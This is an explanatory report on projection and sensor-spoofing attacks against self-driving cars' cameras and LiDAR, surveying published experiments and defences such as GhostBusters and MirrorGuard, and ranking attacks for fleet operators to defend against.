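# Defending self-driving vehicles against projection attacks through software and sensor updates

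## What a projection attack is and how it reaches a vehicle's decisions

On a closed road, researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the asphalt ahead of a Tesla Model X travelling at 18 miles per hour on cruise control. The car treated the picture as an obstacle and braked to 14 miles per hour.

Spoofing a sensor means feeding it a false signal that it accepts as genuine. A projection attack does this with visible or infrared light, which the attacker may cast on a surface, show on a screen or send into the sensor itself. A phantom is an object that the vehicle perceives but that is not physically there.

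A projection attack doesn't require access to the car's computers. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes a test with false lane lines projected onto a track. It places the attack in the scene itself, before the camera captures it. Encryption and signed software don't help, because the image that reaches the computer accurately records the light that entered the lens. A defender has to judge what the image shows. A company with thousands of cars already on the road has to rely mostly on new software to do this, since adding sensors means bringing every car into a workshop.

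### What the sensors measure

A camera records how much light of each colour arrives from each direction. The resulting flat picture is detailed enough for reading a speed limit or the colour of a traffic light, but it contains no distances, so software has to infer them from perspective or by comparing the views of several cameras. Cameras also perform poorly in low light, according to *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026). More fundamentally, a pixel records the light that a patch of road sent towards the lens, and its value can be the same whether paint or a projector produced that light.

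LiDAR (light detection and ranging) supplies its own light. The sensor fires short infrared laser pulses and times the echoes. Since a pulse travels out and back, the distance is

*d* = *ct*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second, and *t* is the time between firing and echo. An echo after 200 nanoseconds puts the surface 30 metres away, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts it by 15 centimetres. The 3D points that a LiDAR measures in one scan form its point cloud. The cloud gives the shape and position of things well, by day and by night, but it carries no colour, so it cannot show whether a traffic light is red.

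The formula works only if the echo comes from the sensor's own pulse and the pulse travelled straight out and straight back. Attackers can violate either condition. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes how they can use their own laser to inject false points into the point cloud. Makers of newer sensors have responded with pulse fingerprinting, which varies the laser pulses so that the LiDAR can recognise its own echoes. Fingerprinting doesn't stop the mirror attacks studied in *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026), because those echoes do come from the car's own pulses. A roadside mirror redirects the pulses towards another object, and the sensor times their return correctly but calculates the distance as if they had travelled in a straight line. If the mirror is 10 metres away and the object is 15 metres from the mirror, the LiDAR reports a surface 25 metres away in the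 direction of the mirror, where there may be only empty road.

Radar measures distance with radio waves, roughly as LiDAR does with light. It also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding, from the change in the echo's frequency (the Doppler effect), and it keeps working in fog and rain. Its resolution is coarser than a camera's or a LiDAR's, so it is better at detecting that something is ahead than at identifying it. A picture projected on the asphalt does not change the radar echo. Many cars also have ultrasonic sensors, which use sound to measure distances of up to a few metres, mostly for parking.

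Spoofing satellite navigation is a different problem because it falsifies the car's estimate of its own position rather than its perception of the objects around it.

### From the signal to the brakes

The projected pedestrian passes through several programs before the car slows down. It starts as a grid of pixel values. A detector, usually a neural network (a program trained on examples), turns the pixels into a list of objects, each with a box, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one picture of the surroundings. Some designs join the raw data before detection, while others match up the finished detections. Tracking links the detections from one frame to the next, which gives the pedestrian a speed and a history, and a prediction module extrapolates where he will go. The planner chooses a path and a speed that keep clear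 of him, and the controller converts the plan into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. Khan and colleagues point out that every module relies on correct output from the one before it.

Many false detections never reach the end of this chain. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), another review, covers 121 papers and graphs how an error at the sensor does or doesn't lead to a physical consequence. An error in one sensor's data has to dominate the fusion step to get any further, and it has to last across frames. The review classes an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames as intermittent at best. Tracking can fill the gaps in an intermittent phantom, because trackers are designed to keep following a real pedestrian through frames in which the detector missed him, and they treat a phantom the same way.

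An attacker can also exploit the vehicle's prediction module. One of the graphs follows a phantom car that an attacker creates by spoofing a LiDAR. To make the planner brake hard at once, the phantom would have to appear very close to the vehicle, and Zhang and colleagues judge that spoofing an object within five metres of a modern sensor remains difficult. A moving phantom at medium range is more feasible. If the tracker follows it for long enough, the prediction module may extend its motion into the vehicle's path, and the planner then brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision. Two experts drew each graph by hand and then reconciled their versions, so the graphs show which attack routes are possible but not how probable they are.

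A phantom can also affect a vehicle's decisions without the detector recognising it. Many driving systems keep an occupancy grid, a map of the surroundings that marks each cell as free or occupied. Bouferroum and colleagues note that mirror phantoms fill cells of this grid and can stop the vehicle even when the detector labels them "unknown". A defence that examines only recognised objects would miss these phantoms.

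### Why a flat image passes for a person

Camera detectors learn from large collections of photographs in which people have marked the objects. Training adjusts the network until its boxes and labels match theirs. The network learns visual features that tend to go with a label, such as the outline of a head above shoulders or a red octagon. A projection made from a photograph of a pedestrian has the same outline, edges and colours as the photograph. The training collections held no projections labelled as fake, so training never penalised the network for putting a box around one. The same weakness leads Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, to mark people in printed advertisements as pedestrians.

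The Model X in the experiment braked for the phantom even though it carried a forward-facing radar and ultrasonic sensors, and light on asphalt has no height for them to detect. The experimenters concluded that such systems rely on the camera to avoid potentially fatal mistakes, such as failing to detect a pedestrian. If they are right, the car had evidence against the phantom but its sensor-fusion rules gave that evidence too little weight, a fault that software can correct.

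Road signs are a harder case because a real stop sign is also flat, so the software cannot use missing depth to distinguish it from a picture of one on a digital billboard. It has to rely on other cues, such as the sign's size, how light falls on it and whether a sign belongs in that place.

### Phantoms, removal attacks and the two errors of a check

In all the cases so far, the attacker adds an object. A removal attack makes a real one vanish from the vehicle's perception. Attackers can use lasers to do either to a LiDAR, according to Bouferroum and colleagues' summary of earlier work. An attack on a camera can also combine the two, leaving the object in place but replacing its meaning with a false one. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey by Gupta and Passerone (2026), reports an experiment in which reflected sunlight led a classifier to read a 30 km/h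 sign as 80 km/h.

A spoofing check is software or circuitry that tests whether a detected object or a sensor signal is genuine. When an attack creates a phantom object, the check can examine that object. When an attack hides a real object, the object is missing from the list of detected objects, so the check must either find a disturbance in the raw signal or compare the list with one from a sensor the attacker did not reach.

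Where there is an object to judge, the check can be right or wrong about it in these ways:

| | Check judges it genuine | Check judges it fake |
|---|---|---|
| Real obstacle | Correct: the car brakes or steers round it | Rejected real object: the car may drive into it |
| Phantom | Accepted phantom: the car brakes for nothing, and a car behind may hit it | Correct: the car drives on |

In simulated drives that Bouferroum and colleagues ran with a mirror phantom and no defence, the vehicle stopped and a following car crashed into it from behind.

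The terms "rejected real object" and "accepted phantom" each have only one meaning. Research papers usually use "false positive" and "false negative" instead, and what those terms refer to varies from paper to paper. Zhang and colleagues call a phantom obstacle a false positive because the detector reported something that was not there. For a program that raises an alarm about fakes, a false positive is a real obstacle that set off the alarm.

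Many checks compute a score *s* for how suspicious an object looks and reject the object if *s* exceeds a threshold *τ*. The rate of rejected real objects is then P(*s* > *τ* | real), and the rate of accepted phantoms is P(*s* ≤ *τ* | phantom). Raising the threshold rejects fewer real objects but accepts more phantoms. If the scores of real objects and phantoms overlap at all, no threshold brings both rates to zero.

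Real objects also far outnumber fake ones. If a fleet meets ten million real obstacles a day and its check wrongly rejects one in a million, it will reject ten real obstacles every day, even when nobody attacks. An error rate that looks negligible in a laboratory test with equal numbers of real and fake objects may therefore be unacceptable on the road.

### Which sensors the current fleets carry

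How much sensor data a check can use depends on the car. Some driverless cars now rely on cameras alone. Until recently, one could assume that a driverless car had LiDAR and that a camera-only system assisted a human driver.

Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars for its sixth-generation driverless system, and Waymo (2026) announced the start of driverless operation with it. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, went onto public streets in Austin in September 2026 with cameras only, according to NDTV Profit's *Tesla Cybercab* (2026). Tesla's *2026 Cybercab Emergency Response Guide* instructs rescue crews to surround the car with a barrier that its cameras can see. The figures below for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and the camera count for Tesla's supervised cars come from Gupta and Passerone, who describe them as indicative.

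| Vehicle | Who drives | Cameras | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, sixth generation | Software alone | 13 | 4 | 6 |
| Zoox robotaxi | Software alone | 14, some of them thermal | 8–12 | 8–20 |
| Tesla Cybercab | Software alone | The only type of sensor | None | None |
| Tesla cars with driver assistance | Software, under a driver's supervision | 8–11 | None | None on Model 3 and Model Y for Europe and the Middle East |

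The survey also lists an imaging radar for Tesla's current hardware, which seems inconsistent with the company's own pages. Tesla states that the Model 3 and Model Y for European and Middle Eastern markets have no radar, and *About Self-Driving*, a chapter of its Cybertruck manual, explains that the self-driving features use the cameras. Systems that still give the driver a role don't always rely on cameras alone. According to the same survey, Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT, which drives by itself under limited conditions, has a forward LiDAR and at least five radars.

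Driverless cars without LiDAR are no longer a novelty. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reported 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymo cars on the Texas register of driverless vehicles in mid-November 2026, though registered cars may not be carrying riders. According to NDTV Profit, Waymo was far ahead across all cities in September, with more than 4,000 vehicles, while Tesla had about 200 without a safety driver.

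Of the cases in the table, the Cybercab gives a defender the fewest options. It has no independent distance measurement to check its cameras against, so its spoofing checks must work from images. A supervised Tesla senses the road in much the same way, but its driver has agreed to stay attentive and can override mistaken braking. Waymo's software can compare a pedestrian in the image with the LiDAR points at the same spot, although an attacker can spoof the LiDAR too.

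### What an update can change

An over-the-air update is new vehicle software delivered wirelessly. Tesla promises owners continuous upgrades to their driver assistance this way. An update can replace the trained models, rewrite the fusion rules, change the thresholds, and add a spoofing check that did not exist when the car left the factory. MirrorGuard, the filter that Bouferroum and colleagues built against mirror phantoms, is one such check. It removes suspect points from an ordinary LiDAR's point cloud before any detector receives them, so an update could add it to cars in service without new hardware.

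Updates can also change some of the sensors' own software, called firmware, though how much depends on the sensor. For example, a firmware update might switch on pulse fingerprinting, but only if the laser driver, the circuit that fires the pulses, can vary them and the receiver can tell the variants apart.

Optics, laser drivers and receiver circuits change only when someone replaces them. When Waymo moved to a new generation of its system, it fitted new 17-megapixel camera chips and re-engineered how its LiDAR illuminates a scene and processes the data internally. Waymo credits the LiDAR upgrades with avoiding distorted point clouds near highly reflective signs. Software may well account for part of that gain, but the gain came with new hardware.

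A software update cannot supply a missing sensor either, so a defence that needs only new software on one fleet may require new hardware on another. A thermal camera can expose a mirror phantom of a car, because the phantom gives off no heat. Zoox's vehicles already carry thermal cameras, so Zoox could in principle add this check through software if the cameras cover the right directions. Waymo lists no thermal cameras among its sensors and would probably have to install them.

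A detector must also keep up with the LiDAR while running on the car's onboard computer. LiDARs commonly scan ten times a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each scan. MirrorGuard takes 59 milliseconds on average on an ordinary processor. Bouferroum and colleagues trained five published neural-network detectors for the same job, and these took 3.3 to 11.2 times as long on that processor, or roughly 200 to 660 milliseconds. They would run faster on a graphics chip, but in a deployed car the driving software is already using that chip.

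## Deciding which attacks to defend against

Every spoofing check takes engineering and processor time and makes the vehicle reject some additional real objects, so a team can't build one for every published attack. The published results are also hard to compare. One group makes a production car stop on a road, another makes a detector miss a model car in a lecture room, and both may report success rates of 100%.

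Five questions make such results comparable:

1. Has anyone shown the attack on a production vehicle?
2. Did it work at driving speed and in daylight?
3. What must the attacker have and know?
4. Did the vehicle's behaviour change, or only a detector's output?
5. How bad is the outcome?

Scoring each answer from one to five and multiplying the scores would treat a lack of testing as evidence of safety, because a "no" to the question about production vehicles often means only that nobody has tried the attack on one. A fleet operator can run that test itself, since it owns the cars and can hire a test track.

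It makes more sense for the answers to lead to one of three decisions. If an attack has changed the behaviour of a moving production car, the team starts building a check. If it has worked only on a parked car or in part of a driving system, the team repeats it on its own cars. If it has worked only on a detector in a laboratory, the team follows the research and waits. An attack can get higher priority if its outcome would be severe, or lower priority if it demands a lot of the attacker. Before making these decisions, the team rules out attacks on sensors that its fleet doesn't carry.

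### The Ben-Gurion experiments

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel created the phantom pedestrian that slowed a Model X. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), they tested two commercial advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). One was Tesla's, in Model X cars with Hardware 2.5 and Hardware 3 computers. The other was the Mobileye 630, a camera unit that warns the driver but doesn't control the car.

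The car in the pedestrian test, which had Hardware 2.5, slowed from 18 to 14 miles per hour. A driver following behind could easily cope with that, so the result matters mainly because the car braked at all. The team had also proposed that an attacker could project from a drone, but local rules prohibited flying drones near roads, so the experiment didn't use one.

A second experiment measured how long a phantom had to appear for the car to detect it. The team projected stop signs at 24 frames per second onto a white screen two metres in front of the car. Each sign lasted one frame (41 milliseconds) in the first video, two frames in the second, and so on up to a full second. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or about ten frames.

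That figure rests on few trials. The video with ten-frame signs contained 15 of them. If the team played it once, detecting all 15 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as low as 82%. The test also used a screen two metres away, so it did not measure detection at driving speed. If a defender used the result to justify ignoring any sign visible for less than half a second, a car at 60 miles per hour would travel 13 metres in that time, and an attacker could show the sign for longer.

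The screen test came closer to a real attack. The team inserted a stop sign into an ordinary advertisement for 500 milliseconds and played it on a 42-inch television standing in the roadway. A Hardware 3 Model X approaching on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, stopped in the middle of the road. Billboards stand beside the road, so the television's position may have made the car more likely to treat the sign as applying to its lane. The Mobileye 630 issued false notifications for both a sign on a screen and a projected one.

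Sources disagree on the display times. On their project page, Nassi and colleagues write that a sign displayed for 125 milliseconds stopped the Tesla, but their detailed description of that experiment gives 500 milliseconds. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), which summarises an article from Wired, lists 420 milliseconds for Tesla and 125 milliseconds for Mobileye. The 125-millisecond figure is therefore probably for the Mobileye unit.

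Nassi and colleagues estimate that the equipment for an attack costs a few hundred dollars, and argue that the attacker needs no special expertise or knowledge of the car's software. That is plausible for an attack with a projector, but an attacker using a digital billboard would also have to break into the computer that runs it, which the owner can protect. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes how an attacker could get around this protection by hiding a false sign in a printed advertisement at the printing house. A Mobileye 630 PRO in a test car identified such an advertisement as a real traffic sign. A check that only looks for projected light would miss this attack, which uses print instead of projection.

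The researchers told Tesla and Mobileye about their findings in a series of emails. They don't think phantoms are programming errors that an "if" statement could fix. They suspect that the Tesla braked without confirmation from its other sensors because it was following a "better safe than sorry" policy. Such a policy is defensible because it means the car rarely ignores a real object.

### What tests on newer cars add

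These experiments used cars from 2020 and earlier, and Tesla has since changed both the computers and the software. The best-known later test appears in a March 2025 video by Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer. A Tesla on Autopilot approached a styrofoam wall painted with a picture of the road ahead and, as Futurism reported, crashed through it. A Lexus with LiDAR stopped in front of the wall, according to Supercar Blondie's *Tesla fan recreates YouTuber’s Wile E. Coyote test*.

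The camera software mistook the wall, a real obstacle, for open road, which is the opposite error from braking for a projected pedestrian. The weakness is closely related, though, because in both cases the software treats a flat picture as three-dimensional.

Tesla's supporters objected that Rober had used Autopilot instead of Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's more advanced system. Kyle Paul, a Tesla owner, repeated the test with FSD on a closed course. He first tested a Model Y with Hardware 3 and FSD version 12.5.4.2, which InsideEVs described as slightly behind the newest version for that computer. The car did not detect the wall on any run, and he had to brake himself. Carscoops reported that a Cybertruck with Hardware 4 then stopped by itself each time.

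In Paul's test, two vehicles from the same manufacturer behaved in opposite ways in front of the same kind of obstacle. This does not establish that Hardware 4 solved the problem, because Paul tried only one vehicle of each kind, and the Cybertruck also differed from the Model Y in its body and probably in its software. A fleet team has to answer the five questions separately for each hardware generation still in service, and an older computer may not be able to run the software that protects a newer one.

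Neither demonstration repeated the attacks that used a projected pedestrian or a stop sign in an advertisement, so they don't show how a camera-only Cybercab would react to either. Tesla could find out in an afternoon on a closed road.

### What daylight does to a projection

How visible a projection is depends on how much other light falls on the surface. A strong indoor projector emits about 3,000 lumens. Spread over two square metres, roughly the area of a door, that gives 1,500 lux (lumens per square metre). Direct sunshine provides around 100,000 lux, so the projection would brighten a sunlit surface by about 1.5%. Under street lamps, which provide perhaps 20 lux, the projection would be much brighter than the surrounding light.

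The decline starts well below daylight. Zhou, Yan and Liu (2024), in *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, attempted a removal attack on a model car at one-tenth scale, indoors. They projected a computed pattern onto the car, filmed it with a phone and counted the frames in which a detector failed to report a car. At 100 lux, from short distances and nearly straight on, the detector YOLOv3 missed it in every frame. Across all the viewing angles at a distance of 1.5 metres, the averages were much lower:

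| Room light | YOLOv3 misses, without and with the attack | Mask R-CNN misses, without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 0% and 59% | 26% and 46% |
| 200 lux | 0% and 31% | 30% and 36% |
| 500 lux | 0% and 23% | 25% and 18% |

At 500 lux, about the level of a well-lit office, Mask R-CNN missed the car less often with the pattern than without it, so the attack no longer had any measurable effect on this detector. Even the 59% for YOLOv3 is well below 90% of frames, the threshold under which Zhang and colleagues class an attack as intermittent at best.

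The attack is also hard to carry out. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the detector's architecture and all its parameters and has access to an identical target object. They report that the attack works only on objects that stand still or move slowly relative to the projector. Manufacturers keep their detectors secret, but this helps only if patterns computed for one detector fail on others. The attack is still worth defending against because a car that doesn't detect a parked vehicle may drive into it.

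Some other optical attacks work in daylight. Billboards are designed to be readable in sunshine, and the mirror that turned a 30 km/h sign into an 80 used sunlight. Gupta and Passerone also describe reflective patches that mislead sign recognition only at night, when the car's headlights shine on them. A robotaxi fleet that operates through the night can't discount an attack just because it fails in daylight.

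### Light that enters the lens

Some attacks don't need a surface in the scene to project onto. When a bright lamp shines into a camera, light bounces between the pieces of glass in the lens and leaves pale polygons in the picture, called ghosts. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) used a projector to place an image of a stop sign inside a ghost, and YOLOv3 detected the sign although there was none in the scene. They could also lay a ghost over a real sign so that a classifier identified it as a different one.

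The ghost-image attacks tested by Man and colleagues reached success rates of 100% at short range, but the rates fell sharply with distance. The number of projector pixels that land in the ghost is proportional to 1/*d*², where *d* is the distance between projector and camera. An image of 32 by 32 pixels at one metre shrinks to 8 by 8 at four metres, too few to show a stop sign in much detail. The attacker must keep the beam on the victim's camera and needs a camera of the same type to prepare the attack. Knowledge of the classifier raises the success rate further. The tests covered three cameras, indoors and outdoors, but measured only the output of image classifiers and not the behaviour of a car.

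Pulsed light can degrade a camera's entire image. Many cameras achieve a high dynamic range (HDR) by taking several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merging them, so that both a dark road and a bright sky keep their detail. This relies on the light staying constant across the exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used a pulsing lamp to put more light into some exposures than into others. Depending on the camera, the merged picture came out too bright, patchy or darker than without the lamp. On a Wyze security camera, 33.7% of the frames lost at least four fifths of their brightness compared with steady light of the same strength.

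In the same comparison, a camera that wasn't using HDR also lost at least half its brightness in 27% of frames. Merging exposures therefore doesn't explain all of the darkening, although the most extreme darkening occurred on other cameras.

The test closest to driving used a comma 3X, an aftermarket device that runs OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. The car was parked, with the lamp three metres in front of the camera. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of the frames, while a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter. OpenPilot's screen showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when an object blocked it, but it showed neither during the attack. Domeke and colleagues could observe only the display and the recorded video, and they don't claim that object detection or planning failed.

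The simulations suggest that the attack has a short range. The effect dropped sharply beyond about ten metres, which a car at 30 miles per hour covers in three quarters of a second. In simulated daylight, the brightness changed by less than about 8% even at the closest distance.

### Patterns that falsify distance

Stereo cameras measure distance by comparing two views. Software looks for the same point in the left and right images and measures how far it has shifted sideways. The distance is

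*Z* = *fB*/*δ*,

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the spacing of the two cameras and *δ* the shift in pixels. A repeating pattern offers several matches that look equally good. In the notation of *DepthVanish* (2025), the cost *C* of matching a point *x* satisfies *C*(*x*, *δ*) ≈ *C*(*x*, *δ* + *ns*) for any whole number *n*, if the pattern repeats every *s* pixels.

If *fB* is 300 and the true shift is 30 pixels, the surface is 10 metres away. But if the stripes repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 40 and 20 pixels fit just as well, giving distances of 7.5 and 15 metres. The shorter estimate makes the car brake too early, and the longer one makes it brake too late.

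Researchers have tested a projection attack on a real vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, which made part of it appear closer to the test vehicle's perception system than it was. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The weakness appeared in several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks. The university's announcement gives no speed, light level or success rate, so it doesn't show whether the attack would work in traffic.

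Repetition alone may not be enough to mislead depth software either. In *DepthVanish*, a patch that only repeated a pattern produced an estimate of 7.1 metres at a true distance of 7. The Florida team, however, found that a small pattern in the right place could influence the depth calculation. The patterns or the depth software may explain the difference, so a team whose cars use stereo cameras would have to test its own software.

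### Malicious attacks, pranks and accidents

None of this work includes a confirmed malicious projection attack on a public road. The Tesla, comma 3X and Florida tests took place on closed or controlled sites. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no attack has happened. Nassi and colleagues point out that a phantom leaves no physical evidence at the scene, and to a passenger it would feel like any other needless braking. But the car's cameras do capture the phantom, so an operator who saves and reviews the images from unexplained braking can compile a better record than the published one.

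Such a record should count only malicious cases as attacks, although the software may respond in the same way to pranks and demonstrations. Projecting a figure to cause a crash is an attack. Holding up a toy stop sign to amuse friends is a prank, and Rober and Paul staged demonstrations.

Phantoms can occur without an attacker. *bAdvertisement* shows one Tesla interpreting a Burger King sign as a stop sign and another interpreting the moon as a yellow traffic light. Sara Rampazzi, who leads the Florida research, notes that misleading stripes also occur naturally, and a fence can create them. Flickering LED lamps had disturbed HDR cameras before anyone proposed using flicker as an attack.

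The frequency of all these phantoms decides whether a check is worth having. Let a fleet meet *N*ₚ phantoms and *N*ᵣ real obstacles a day. A check that catches a share *q* of the phantoms and rejects a share *r* of the real objects does more good than harm only if

*N*ₚ*qC*ₚ > *N*ᵣ*rC*ᵣ,

where *C*ₚ is the average cost of braking for a phantom and *C*ᵣ that of ignoring a real obstacle. If the check wrongly rejects ten real obstacles a day, as in the earlier example, the fleet would have to meet more than ten phantoms a day for the check to pay off, even if it caught every phantom and both errors cost the same. Hitting a pedestrian is far worse than braking for nothing, so the true break-even point is higher.

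Malicious attacks alone may never reach that number, but accidental phantoms might reach it because the moon and the burger signs are there every day. Attacks could also increase quickly if someone posted a successful one online, which is a reason to have a check ready before incidents are frequent enough to justify switching it on.

### Scoring the attacks

Among attacks on cameras, phantoms on roads and screens are the first to defend against, because they have changed the behaviour of moving production cars and require little from the attacker. The painted wall has done this too, with a worse outcome, but an attacker would have to put up a wall across a road unnoticed. Using a projected pattern to hide an object from detection moves up one step because the outcome is serious. Lens-flare ghosts stay last because they work only at short range and have to be aimed.

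LiDAR spoofing also moves up the list, because a team whose cars have LiDAR will want to use it to detect phantoms that fool the cameras, and it can't rely on an undefended sensor. Gupta and Passerone describe a spoofing attack that changed the objects detected by Apollo, Baidu's driving software, but that result alone would only justify repeating the attack on the team's own cars.

In the table, "open" marks a point that the experiments described above leave unsettled.

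| Attack | Production vehicle? | Driving speed and daylight? | What the attacker needs | What changed | Worst likely outcome | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian projected on the road | Yes, Tesla Model X | 18 mph; daylight open | A projector near the road | Behaviour: the car slowed | Collision from behind | Build a check |
| False sign in a screen advertisement | Yes, Tesla Model X; also the Mobileye 630 unit | Moving car; daylight open | Control of a screen near the road | Behaviour: the Tesla stopped; Mobileye gave false notifications | Stop in traffic, collision from behind | Build a check |
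| Painted wall (not a projection) | Yes, Tesla with Hardware 3; a Hardware 4 Cybertruck stopped | Moving car; paint needs no darkness | A large wall on the road | Behaviour: the car failed to brake | Collision with the wall | Test each hardware generation |
| Pattern that misleads stereo depth | Real vehicle; model open | Open | A projected pattern on another car | Distance estimate, enough to trigger braking | Needless braking, or braking too late | Test, if the fleet uses stereo |
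| Pulsed light against HDR cameras | Aftermarket comma 3X in a parked car | No; weak in simulated daylight | A pulsing lamp, close by and in line of sight | Camera picture and displayed path | Hidden obstacle | Test |
| Pattern projected on a vehicle | No, model car indoors | No; weak at 500 lux | Full knowledge of the detector; a slow or parked target | Detector output | Collision with the hidden vehicle | Test |
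| Ghost image through lens flare | No, separate cameras | No; outdoor test without a car | An aimed projector and a camera of the same type | Classifier or detector output | False or altered sign | Follow the research |
| LiDAR spoofing | Driving software; production cars open | Simulated drives for mirror phantoms; road results open | A laser, or a mirror by the road | Detected objects; vehicle behaviour in simulation | Needless stop, or collision with a hidden object | Build a check, if the fleet has LiDAR |

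## Building checks for camera images

The first checks to build are for phantoms on roads and screens, which reach the car through its cameras.

A check for projection attacks has to examine the camera image itself, because monitoring the onboard computer won't reveal them. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, projected false lane lines strongly changed the steering of small test vehicles, while processing time and frame rate stayed about normal.

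Nassi and colleagues compared hundreds of phantoms with images of real objects and found seven cues that can separate them: size, viewing angle, focus, context, surface, light and depth. Their check, GhostBusters, uses the last four.

### How GhostBusters examines a sign

After a detector draws a box around a road sign, GhostBusters crops the sign and its surroundings from the frame and turns them into four small images, one for each of four neural networks. The group's patent application, *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), gives the images' dimensions.

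The context network receives an area one ninth the size of the frame, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, with a 45 by 45 pixel square blanked out in the middle. The blank square hides the sign, so the network can only learn whether signs usually stand in such surroundings. By contrast, *bAdvertisement* found that leading detectors and the Mobileye 630 PRO ignore both a sign's colour and its context.

The surface network receives a tight crop of the sign in full colour, where bricks or leaves may show through a projection. The light network receives a similar crop that keeps only the largest of each pixel's red, green and blue values. A projected sign is usually brighter than a painted one.

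The depth network needs two consecutive frames. An algorithm computes the optical flow, which is the distance and direction that each part of the picture has moved between the frames, and encodes it as colours. When the car drives forward, a point that appears *x* pixels from the spot the car is heading for moves outwards by about

*x*Δ/*Z*

pixels, where Δ is the distance the car has travelled and *Z* the distance to the point. At 18 miles per hour and 30 frames per second, Δ is 27 centimetres. With *x* at 300 pixels, a point on a sign 20 metres away moves 4 pixels, and a point on a building 60 metres away moves 1.3. A real sign therefore shifts against its background, but a sign projected on the building moves with the wall.

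Nassi and colleagues trained a fifth network, the combiner, to make the final decision. Its inputs are activations from an inner layer of each of the other four networks, which are the numbers a network computes shortly before it classifies a sample as "real" or "fake". A majority vote would use only the classifications, which hold less detail. The method of combining matters because the four networks disagreed on 90% of the samples.

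### What GhostBusters got right and wrong

The images came from a dashcam. One set shows real signs on city streets at night, and the other shows 40 kinds of phantom sign projected onto nine surfaces, filmed as the team drove past. According to *Protecting Autonomous Cars from Phantom Attacks* (2023), the group's later article, the team trained the networks on 20,432 images from these sets and tested them on another 5,108. They trained the context network on a further 20,658 images of roadsides, with and without a sign in the middle.

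GhostBusters' main reported result is a true-positive rate of 0.994 at a false-positive rate of zero. The patent application counts a phantom as a positive, so GhostBusters accepted 0.6% of the phantoms as real and rejected no real signs. The team chose a threshold that let every real sign in the test images pass, then measured how many phantoms it caught in the same images. Tests on other images would be needed to show whether the false-positive rate stays at zero.

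A single network trained for the same task did worse, but the two publications disagree on how much worse. The article gives it a true-positive rate of 0.976 and the patent application 0.906, so it accepted either four or sixteen times as many phantoms as the committee. The patent application also lists the results for smaller committees:

| Networks used | Phantoms caught when no real sign is rejected |
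|---|---|
| Context | 4.9% |
| Depth | 15.0% |
| Surface | 79.6% |
| Surface and light | 0% |
| Surface and depth | 99.0% |
| Surface, light and depth | 99.3% |
| All four | 99.4% |
| Single network for comparison | 90.6% |

The surface and depth networks together provide almost all of the accuracy. Adding the context network to the other three gains a tenth of a percentage point, or at most about five of the 5,108 test images. On this evidence, a team short of processor time could start with those two networks.

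The combined surface and light check catches 0% of phantoms, which is surprising because surface alone catches 80%. The result is probably due to how the team set the threshold. If even one real sign gets a more suspicious score than every phantom, a threshold high enough to avoid flagging that sign will miss all the phantoms. A different set of test images could change several of these figures considerably.

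The article also reports that the phantoms fooled seven published sign detectors in 81.2% to 99.7% of cases without GhostBusters, and in less than 1% on average with it.

GhostBusters is small, with about one million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and took an average of 1.2 milliseconds per sign. The team measured this on a desktop graphics card that processed signs in batches of 500. A car usually has only one or two signs in view, and a sign processed alone may take longer than that average. It would probably still take well under the 33 milliseconds available for each frame from a camera running at 30 frames per second.

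### Why a committee is harder to fool

A single network tends to rely on whichever cue separates the training images most easily. For projected signs at night, that cue is brightness, so an attacker could defeat the network by matching the brightness of a real sign. The context and depth networks never receive the sign's brightness, so they must learn other differences between real and projected signs.

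Fooling the surface network can also make it harder to fool the context network. Projecting a sign onto a smooth wall avoids the brick pattern that the surface network would detect, but traffic signs rarely appear in the middle of a smooth wall, so the context network is more likely to flag it. Depth is even harder to fake, because a projector changes only the wall's colours, not its shape.

Nassi and colleagues tested this argument with eight white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the networks' parameters. The committee's accuracy exceeded that of the individual networks by more than 50% on average. This is good evidence for using a committee, but a comparison with weaker checks doesn't show how many phantoms would still get through. A team would need the committee's error rates under attack before relying on it.

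### Where the GhostBusters results stop

The patent application claims protection against phantom pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights, but the test contained only road signs. GhostBusters' ability to detect the projected pedestrian that slowed the Model X is therefore unproven.

All the real signs in the training images came from city streets at night. A sign in full sunshine may be brighter than anything in those images, and the light network could misclassify it as a projection. Projectors are weak in daylight, so switching the check off then would reduce protection against them only slightly, but it would leave the car exposed to false signs on billboards.

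Some real signs also resemble phantoms. A speed-limit sign bolted to a tunnel wall doesn't shift against its background, so the depth network can't distinguish it from a projection. An electronic speed-limit sign gives off light, as a phantom does. If GhostBusters rejects real signs on the road, it will probably reject these first. A fleet operator can collect thousands of pictures of them from its own cars before release.

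### Measuring depth over several frames

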